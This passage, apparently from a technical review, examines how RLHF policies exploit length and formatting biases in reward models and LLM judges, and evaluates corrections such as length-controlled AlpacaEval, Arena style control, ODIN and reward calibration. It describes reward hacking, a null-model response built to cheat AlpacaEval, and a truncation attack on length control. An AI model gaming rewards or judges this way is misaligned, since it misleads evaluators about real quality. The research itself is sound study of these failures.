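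Lists can add at most 0.75 points here, so quality supplies most of the gain once the penalty is weak enough. If the easy feature were length, with a variance of 1 and the same bonus per unit, quality's share would stay at 9% no matter how weak the penalty became.

GRPO makes the change sharper because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose half the answers in a group have a list, which adds 1 point to the reward, and quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. The total standard deviation is about 0.58, so a 0.3-point difference in quality changes the advantage by about 0.5. Once every answer has a list, the bonus cancels and the same difference changes the advantage by 1.

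Formatting also takes few tokens, but the KL divergence needed to add it is small mainly where the starting model already uses it often. Putting a list in every answer requires a divergence of at least $-\ln p_0$, where $p_0$ is the fraction of the starting model's answers that already have one. In Zhang and colleagues' starting model, 27% of answers have lists, so the minimum is about 1.3, less than for best-of-16. Only 0.37% have bold text, so the minimum for bold text is about 5.6, close to best-of-1,000.

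An answer full of bold text and lists can keep every word, whereas a constant embedding erases what was in the image. Extreme formatting therefore doesn't force quality down, as extreme length might. Saturated formatting would pass test 3 only if the reward model stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones once both were formatted.

The prediction that pressure returns to quality has two weak points. First, although a response either has a list or doesn't, a policy can still add more bullets, more bold words or a second kind of formatting, which may be easier than improving the content. Second, lists don't suit every question, so the share of responses that contain them may level off well below 100%.

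These studies do not show saturation. The share of answers with lists reached about 64% with best-of-N sampling in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and about 50% after training in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. A direct test would be to continue training until nearly every answer had the formatting feature, then check whether quality began to improve faster.

### Style against substance

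Researchers can compare reward models on formatted answers without waiting for a policy to saturate. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the good answer with each version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the *easy* comparisons the good answer has the richer style, in the *normal* ones the styles match, and in the *hard* ones the bad answer has the richer style.

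In one example, a reward model scored answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
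| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on older Skywork data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The model in the first row had the best average score in 2024, but it did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. The next two rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which stresses the quality of its preference data. In the last row, from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a new reward model trained on the older data repeated the old result, which suggests that the data matter a great deal.

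These scores can be used to roughly estimate how much style counts relative to correctness, if we assume that the score gap between good and bad answers is normally distributed across pairs and that a richer style adds a fixed bonus. The bonus is half the difference between the easy and hard accuracies, after converting both to standard deviations. The average effect of correctness is the normal accuracy, converted the same way. For the 2024 model, both are about 0.66 standard deviations. For the 8-billion-parameter V2 model, the bonus is about 0.44 and the effect of correctness about 1.07, so style counts roughly 40% as much as correctness.

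The normal comparisons bear most directly on test 3, because matched styles cancel the bonus just as saturation would. Only a third of them use Markdown for both answers, but the 8-billion-parameter V2 model averaged 85.7%, so even with every concise and detailed comparison correct, it must have got at least about 57% of the Markdown ones right. It therefore distinguishes good answers from bad ones when both are formatted, which counts against test 3. The same calculation gives no useful minimum for the 2024 model. That model was also much better on safety (95.7% over all styles) than on mathematics (60.6%) or code (54.5%), so its normal score is weak evidence about subtle errors.

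Style can still dominate reward model scores in ordinary conversation. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred an answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted. Five reward models matched the voters' choices in only 20% to 51% of these cases. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model, one of the five, scored 60% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons but 23% on these votes. Some of this gap comes from how the cases were selected. If people usually favour longer and more formatted answers, even a sensible predictor will often be wrong on the exceptions.

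Other recent tests find that the problem persists in strong models and extends beyond visible formatting. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a leading Skywork V2 model remain highly susceptible to several. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. This resemblance accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for individual models. Work on removing such biases has also produced finer measures. For example, *SteerRM* (2026) uses the score gap between Markdown and plain versions of the same text, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses paragraph counts.

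However, a good score on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee good training. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that higher accuracy on hard chat comparisons went with less style-dependent policies, but they compared only four reward models. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models that act as reward models and have similar accuracy on three standard benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in training with either one, but one of the resulting policies became much worse at general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks.

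## What remains of the gains when length and style are held fixed?

Zhang and colleagues reported that online iterative DPO raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate from 10.2% to 33.1%. Whether such a gain reflects better answers depends on how the adjustment works.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a length correction for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's developers originally didn't correct for length because people's preference for long answers was similar to the judge's. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit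 the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

### Estimating a win rate at equal length

Switching models can change the judge's preference through the content of the answers, which Dubois and colleagues treat as a *direct effect*. It can also have a *mediated effect* through length, if the new model writes more and the judge likes longer answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the new model would win with the direct effect alone, if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

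To separate the effects, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With the baseline's own terms absorbed into the others, the predicted probability of a win on instruction $x$ is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(d)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\big).$$

The model term $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge responds to that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra word matters less once an answer is much longer than the other. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

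If the model term is −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, the standardised length difference is 1 and the instruction term is ignored, then the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The total is 0.41, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 60%. Setting the length term to zero leaves −0.2, which corresponds to a controlled win rate of 45%. The model therefore beats the baseline in the raw comparison but would lose to it at equal length. Because tanh never exceeds 1, even much longer answers could raise the raw win rate only to about 65%.

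The actual score is the average of this prediction over all 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models together, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

The regression estimates the length coefficient by comparing results across instructions. If a model wins more often where its answer is much longer than the baseline's, the regression attributes that pattern to length, whether or not the extra words were useful.

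### What changed on AlpacaEval

To see how easily a developer could manipulate the score, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to be either as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
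| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points. Controlling for length shrank that range to about 10 points and nearly eliminated it for Mixtral. Relative to the size of the scores, the variation between prompts fell from 25% to 10%.

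In percentage points, however, the improvement was small or absent for some models. Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15.2 to 12.1 points, and GPT-3.5's rose from 5.4 to 6.2. These scores are compatible with two explanations. Asking these models for detail may have produced better answers, in which case the controlled score should rise, or the regression may have removed too little of the judge's preference for length.

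Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be chance. The result is a little surprising, because Arena's voters also like longer answers and its ranking did not correct for length at the time. If the voters and the GPT-4 judge had favoured length equally, correcting only AlpacaEval's ranking should have reduced the agreement. The judge therefore probably favoured length more than the voters did.

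Hu and colleagues found that people preferred detailed answers about as strongly as GPT-4 did, but they compared answers that three models had written to the study's instructions. The AlpacaEval leaderboard also included models whose developers may have tuned them to score well with its judge.

Most models with short answers gained from the correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Dubois and colleagues report that the largest drops in rank were among open-source models trained with RLHF. For example, a version of Mistral that Snorkel trained with DPO wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's. Its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it and two other open models near the top each dropped eight places.

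These changes are consistent with the idea that developers of open models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, but Dubois and colleagues did not test that idea. Rank is also a poor measure of how much a model relied on length. In the part of the leaderboard they print, guanaco-13b fell the most, dropping 12 places when its score went from 3.5% to 3.0%. Scores near the bottom are so close that half a point can move a model many places.

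The same results include one system before and after optimisation. Samba-CoE-v0.2 had a raw win rate of 21.8%, which rose to 27.0% with best-of-16 sampling. With length controlled, the win rate rose from 27.6% to 31.5%. The gain was 5.2 points before the correction and 3.9 after it, so about three-quarters of it remained. Length could contribute less here than in the PPO runs on WebGPT because the answers grew by only 7%, and best-of-16 is also a mild form of optimisation.

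### Adjusting people's votes

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' votes, with a strength for each model in place of a reward for each answer.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind the site added *style control* to this calculation. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

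$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the models and each $z_k$ is a difference in style between their answers. The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, the difference is divided by the sum of the two values and then normalised. Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

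Arena uses one set of style coefficients for all models, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval has a separate length coefficient for each model. LMSYS fitted Arena's coefficients in three versions of the regression.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

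If the normalised features have a standard deviation of 1, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer would have a 56% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. A model whose answer has one standard deviation more lists would have less than a 51% chance. When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from lists appearing in longer answers. Voters still gave formatting some weight of its own, but much less than they gave length.

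Even so, controlling for style noticeably changed the ranking. The table shows the overall rank of several models in August 2024. Four of them start at sixth because models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
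| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked level with much larger ones but fell below them when length and style were held fixed. On a subset of hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to tie for 1st. ChatGPT-4o-latest remained 1st in every version of the ranking, so length and Markdown alone don't explain its rank.

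Style only partly explains GPT-4o mini's original position. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looks at the model's individual contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and describes a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, but also finds that Claude refused too many requests. Refusals are not among the four style features, so if people vote against an unnecessary refusal, the controlled ranking still gives the model that answered some of the credit it deserves.

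### Style control since 2025

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to an answer's emoji count and emotional tone, because recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which introduced a rival leaderboard that September, also corrects for length and Markdown, and adds a correction for loading time. Showdown's users strongly preferred longer and more formatted answers, so this preference isn't limited to Arena's visitors.

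Arena made style control the default for ordinary chat between April and August 2025. A copy of the ranking on Hugging Face from early April still listed the style-controlled rank in a separate column, where Grok 3 was third instead of first. When Arena relaunched its website in May, it described style control as a feature but did not call it the default. On 26 August, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking because style had different effects in search. This exception implies that style control was already the default for chat.

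Style control remains part of Arena's ranking in 2026. In April, Arena released the complete history of its leaderboards, with controlled and uncontrolled versions for text, vision, search and documents. A third-party tracker, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, labels the controlled text ranking of 28 October as the default view.

Arena has also added corrections unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. In these contests people tended to favour the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias.

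### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Style control does not affect which version of a model a developer submits. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on LMArena's leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review, tightened its rules and said it would add the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

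The case shows that a highly ranked model may not be the one the public receives. It is weaker evidence about length, because the statement leaves unclear whether Meta had customised length, formatting, tone or the usefulness of the content. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a December 2025 post about its ranking software, includes an example ranking without style control, in which the experimental version was ninth, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

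Developers can also improve their position by choosing among variants. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised undisclosed private testing on Arena, which let some developers report their scores selectively. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 6 points. The highest score would be about 9 points too high on average, so publishing only that one would create the appearance of progress.

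LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these claims and argues that new votes soon remove the selection bias. But LMArena agreed to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The label would stay until the released model received 2,000 new votes.

### What the correction can miss

Correcting for length can remove real gains in quality. In the worked example, the correction lowers the win rate from 60% to 45% whether the extra words were padding or an explanation that made the answer more useful. LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Its analysis is observational, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of useful reasoning. Arena warns of the same problem with tone, since more positive answers may also be better.

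The correction can also remove too little of the effect of length. If a policy makes every answer longer than the baseline's by the same standardised amount, the length term is constant across instructions, so the regression can't distinguish it from the model term. A general advantage from length can then be mistaken for one from quality. This matters for RLHF because it could lengthen a policy's answers on nearly every prompt.

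Someone who knows the length-control formula can exploit it as well. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4 and cut most of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Short answers then almost always lost, and answers of equal length usually won. The regression therefore attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

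They blocked most of this attack with *regularisation*, a penalty on large values of the length coefficient. The penalty makes the regression explain poor results with the model term first and use length only for what remains. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. They report no noticeable effect on the scores of ordinary models. However, when a policy lengthens all its answers equally, the penalty also makes the regression attribute more to the model term, so it can't correct for uniform lengthening.

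Other corrections have their own weaknesses. The length-balanced win rate averages a model's results separately over the instructions where its answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then combines the two averages, so if one group contains only a few answers, those few have a large influence. The same truncation attack raised this score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regularised regression. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference limited the gain to 3.6 points. But this score was more sensitive to requests for short or long answers, and its rank correlation with Arena was 0.96, slightly below the regression's 0.98.

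Controlling for length does not stop a response from deceiving the judge in some other way. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) built a "null model" that returns the same response to every instruction. The response answers none of them, so people would presumably never prefer it, yet its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%.

The null model is much like the network that gives every image the same embedding. The quality of the answer does not affect the judge's verdict, which is what tests 2 and 3 require. But Zheng and colleagues designed the response to cheat the benchmark. Their result proves that a judge can have this weakness. It does not show that a policy would learn to exploit it during RLHF, or that adding length would lead a policy to it.

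### What surviving gains mean for test 4

Test 4 is whether quality stalls or falls to its floor. If a policy's improvement came entirely from length, and the correction worked perfectly, its controlled win rate would not change with training. The gains of 22.9 points from Zhang and colleagues' online DPO and 3.9 points from best-of-16 are therefore evidence against a complete stall, at least in quality as judged by GPT-4.

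Length-controlled AlpacaEval doesn't correct for the GPT-4 judge's bias toward bold text. Bold text became much more common during the same online DPO training, so some of the gain that remains after controlling for length may come from formatting.

If a gain appears only when GPT-4 is the judge, changing the judge might reveal that. Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus and then with Mistral Large, and the order of the five models they compared did not change. The ranking is therefore less likely to reflect one judge's biases, but all three judges could be biased toward the same style. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

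Human votes are not a complete measure of quality either. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of factual claims. Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, since good communication matters, but that style that hides errors is a greater danger. AI agents with web search checked more than two million claims from answers on the site. About 87% of the claims in ordinary chats were true. Models with higher preference scores were only slightly more factual on average.

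Preference scores had risen over time for nearly every developer, but OpenAI was the only one whose flagship models had also become steadily more factual. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's models had stayed about the same for the past year. This stall in factuality while preference scores kept rising resembles test 4. But a true-claim rate of 87% is far above a floor, and other parts of quality could have improved. These figures also don't connect the stall to length or to training against a reward model.

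A leaderboard gives only limited evidence about training because it compares finished models. Two entries may differ in size, pretraining data and supervised examples as well as in RLHF, so we can't attribute a gap between their scores to any one stage. Even when both come from the same starting model, their final scores don't show how performance changed during training. For example, a score for only the final policy would not have shown the early peak in Park and colleagues' DPO run.

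The policy's own reward model is missing as well. Even the length-only reward produced gains in judged quality, so a gain that remains after controlling for length isn't enough to decide test 3.

A corrected leaderboard cannot settle test 5 either. Setting the length term to zero changes a model's score after training, but the policy still learned under a reward that favoured length. Researchers have to change the reward and train again to find out whether the policy would have improved more without that incentive.

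## What happened when the length bias was taken out of the reward?

If the reward for length was limiting quality, removing it should let quality improve, as test 5 requires. Balancing the preference data by length had mixed results, partly because it discards data. Later methods keep all the data and try to separate the part of the reward that comes from length. Some do this inside the reward model, some correct its scores afterwards, and others change the DPO loss.

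### A separate output for length

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with two outputs, called heads, computed from the same internal representation of an answer. The length head $r_L$ is meant to capture the reward for length, and the quality head $r_Q$ is meant to capture the rest. They trained the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss so that the sum $r_Q + r_L$ predicts the labellers' choices. They then discarded the length head and trained the policy against $r_Q$ alone.

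To get each kind of reward into the right head, they add the loss

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it. Another term pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards right angles, so that they use different directions in the representation.

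These extra terms have a degenerate solution in which all the quality head's weights are zero. Every answer then gets the same score, which removes any correlation with length but also any information about quality. This is the same kind of failure as the constant embedding in self-supervised learning. Chen and colleagues guard against it with weight normalisation, which rescales each head's weights before computing the losses. The Bradley–Terry loss should also discourage it, since the length head alone would predict the labels less well.

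The model was trained on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the preference correctly.

| Test pairs | Standard reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Preferred answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |
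| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |

The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy fell by less than one point, whereas balancing the WebGPT data had reduced it almost to chance.

However, the quality head still favours longer answers. The figures in the table imply that it prefers the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard model and 66% for the labellers. Some of its accuracy therefore probably comes from length.

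A correlation near zero can hide a preference for longer answers because Chen and colleagues compute it across answers to many different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, with scores of 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words, with scores of 0 and 1. The longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts, but the correlation over all four answers is exactly zero. Training could easily produce a similar result, since lowering every score for one prompt by the same amount doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. The model can then satisfy the decorrelation term by lowering scores on prompts with longer answers, while still rewarding length within each prompt.

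### Better answers at the same length

Even this partial correction improved the policies. Chen and colleagues trained policies from Vicuna-7B, using PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning method called ReMax. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts. The score was 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a policy that won 50% of comparisons and lost 30% scored 70.

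Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the ODIN paper compared scores at each answer length instead of comparing average scores. It plotted each checkpoint's score against its average length, across many training configurations, and took the best score achieved with each reward model at each length. At 210 tokens or more, ODIN's curve was always above the standard reward model's. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens, so ODIN had the advantage even where answers had hardly grown.

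Picking the best of many runs selects partly for luck, but this should have helped the standard reward model, because its results came from a larger search. That search included runs with a length penalty and runs that capped extreme rewards.

Eight college students also compared answers from policies matched for average length, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. At all three lengths, they preferred ODIN's policies to those trained with the standard reward and a length penalty, and the gap widened as the answers got longer. The widening gap would make sense if the standard policies made their answers longer mainly by padding. Each comparison used only 60 prompts, and the guidelines asked raters to consider brevity, although matching the lengths should have limited the effect of that instruction.

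On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 32.7% to about 34.6% with ODIN and to 33.7–33.9% with the standard reward. With either reward, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within one point of Vicuna's.

The better answers at equal length are evidence that the preference data contain a usable signal about quality. They look like a pass on test 5, but they don't establish that the standard reward model was already using that signal. ODIN trains a new reward model, and its quality head may have learned something that the standard model had not.

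### Subtracting the average reward at each length

A correction that leaves the reward model untouched can settle that question. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward is the sum of an unbiased reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias as the average reward $\hat r(\ell)$ of answers about $\ell$ characters long. The corrected lead of answer $y_1$ over answer $y_2$ is then

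$$\big[r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\big].$$

For example, suppose answers of about 1,000 characters get an average reward of 2.0, and answers of about 2,000 characters get 2.6. A long answer with a reward of 2.7 beats a short one with 2.3 by 0.4. But long answers score 0.6 higher on average, so after the correction the short answer is ahead by 0.2.

Huang and colleagues estimate the average reward at each length with locally weighted regression. At each length, the method fits a straight line to the rewards of answers of similar length, giving more weight to those closest in length. The resulting curve can therefore capture a nonlinear relationship between length and reward. The method needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

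The method assumes that longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones. If longer answers are better, it removes reward that they should get. Huang and colleagues therefore describe an optional constant that sets how much of the estimated bias to subtract.

The correction raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The paper attributes that figure to a version that applies a fixed length penalty before the regression. The regression alone lowered the scores of five models, but by no more than about one point. The correlation between reward and length, ignoring its sign, fell from an average of 0.29 to 0.02 across the models.

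Applying the same method to formatting, with the number of headers, lists and bold strings in place of length, raised the RewardBench score by 1.86 points on average. Formatting bias was evidently reducing these models' accuracy too, though less than length bias did.

Huang and colleagues also used eight of the reward models to rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers. Calibration brought all eight rankings closer to a length-adjusted version of Chatbot Arena's ranking, but only six closer to the unadjusted version. Part of the improvement may therefore come from applying similar corrections to the rewards and to the Arena ranking.

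A fixed penalty is simpler but has to suit the scale of each reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues tried subtracting 0.001 points per character. They measured how much a language model's win rate varied when they asked it for brief, ordinary or detailed answers. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7b, this measure was 37.8% both with and without the penalty, because the penalty was tiny compared with the model's scores. Calibration reduced it to 11.8%.

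### Training on the calibrated reward

Huang and colleagues then used the calibrated rewards for DPO. The starting model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer with the highest reward became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. The table shows the results with FsfairX, a reward model strongly biased towards length. The benchmark column shows the average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

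| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original reward | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Fixed penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated reward | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B before DPO | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Original reward | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
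| Calibrated reward | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

With the calibrated reward, Llama's answers were 5% shorter than before DPO, yet its win rate more than doubled. A second reward model gave similar results with both language models.

This is strong evidence against collapse because calibration adds no information about which of two equally long answers is better. Their estimated biases cancel, so the corrected lead is the same as the original one. If the calibrated reward led Llama to write better answers at roughly its old length, the original reward model must already have scored better answers higher at that length. FsfairX therefore fails test 3, at least for answers of about 1,900 characters.

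Quality also improved under the original reward, with Llama's length-controlled win rate rising by 18 points. The fix therefore added to that improvement rather than restarting a stalled one as in test 5.

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, so some of the gain could come from formatting, as with the online DPO results from Zhang and colleagues.

The benchmark averages fell below their starting values in every run, even though judged quality rose. Calibration reduced this loss by about a third to two-thirds across the four combinations of language model and reward model. The length bias may have caused part of the loss, but the rest must have another cause. Huang and colleagues suspect that a high learning rate contributed to Gemma's larger losses.

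The Gemma runs also suggest that some additional length was useful. With the fixed penalty, Gemma's answers were slightly shorter than before DPO. With calibration, they were 18% longer than before DPO, and the win rate was two points higher than with the penalty.

### When the reward for length levels off

Some corrections assume that each extra word earns the same bonus. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead train a small network to learn the shape of the bias. Their method has three stages:

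1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the usual length bias.
2. They train the small network to predict that model's rewards from length alone.
3. They continue training the reward model with a loss that keeps it accurate on the labels but penalises any correlation with the small network's predictions. Every eight steps they switch between training the reward model and training the small network, which can then detect any bias that has changed shape.

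In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, reward rose almost linearly with length for short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. A linear penalty large enough to cancel the bias in short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much.

The curve's shape also affects whether this is a case of collapse, because a policy can't keep raising its reward by writing more if the bonus levels off. Length would then behave more like lists than like the steadily rewarded length in the two-input model, so the pressure to improve quality should become relatively stronger on the flat part of the curve. But a policy can write answers much longer than those in the training data, and the curve may have a different shape at those lengths.

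The correction lowered accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, raised it on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter, and slightly reduced accuracy overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is not a loss of ability, because a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on pairs where the longer answer was preferred without understanding the text. Those pairs make up 58% of the test set, so a biased model can gain accuracy by relying on length. They report that the corrected reward model also improved length-controlled win rates and reduced verbosity, both in best-of-8 sampling and when used to relabel the DPO data.

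Their correlation penalty, like ODIN's, is computed over batches that mix prompts. A reward model could therefore reduce the penalty partly by shifting its scores for some prompts relative to others.

Ng and colleagues try to remove the bias by first learning a representation of the prompt and response that is unrelated to a chosen measure, such as length, and then training the reward model on that representation. They prove that the factors unrelated to the measure can be separated from the rest with suitable data, provided that any change involving the spurious factors shows up when the measure changes. The measure needs only two values, such as "long" and "short".

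The guarantee depends on a strict definition of "spurious" that includes any factor that varies with the chosen measure, even one people have good reason to value. If complete answers tend to be longer, removing the length bias could remove the reward for completeness along with the reward for padding. Ng and colleagues report more robust reward models on both artificial and real text, but a reward can be robust to changes in length and still leave out something useful.

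### A length term in the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward scores to correct, so the fix has to go into the loss. Park and colleagues, whose ordinary DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the training data, subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeat the DPO derivation. If $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the new loss is

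$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big).$$

The added term acts as a penalty on length despite its plus sign. When the chosen answer is longer, the term already explains part of the labeller's choice, so the pair changes the policy less. Pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter change the policy more, because length would not predict that choice.

For example, with $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5 inside the brackets. At the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero, this reduces the pair's weight in the update from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

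Park and colleagues compared runs with and without the length term at three KL penalty strengths, using 256 sampled answers for each evaluation. The term made the answers much shorter. At the same KL strength, the win rate rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4, the judge, tends to rate long answers higher, so the text that was cut had probably contributed little.

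They got large gains at equal length only when they also weakened the KL penalty. This matches the two-input model with a fixed $\beta$, in which removing the reward for length doesn't by itself change quality. If length had been blocking progress, as it does under collapse, adding the length term should have clearly improved quality without any change to the KL penalty.

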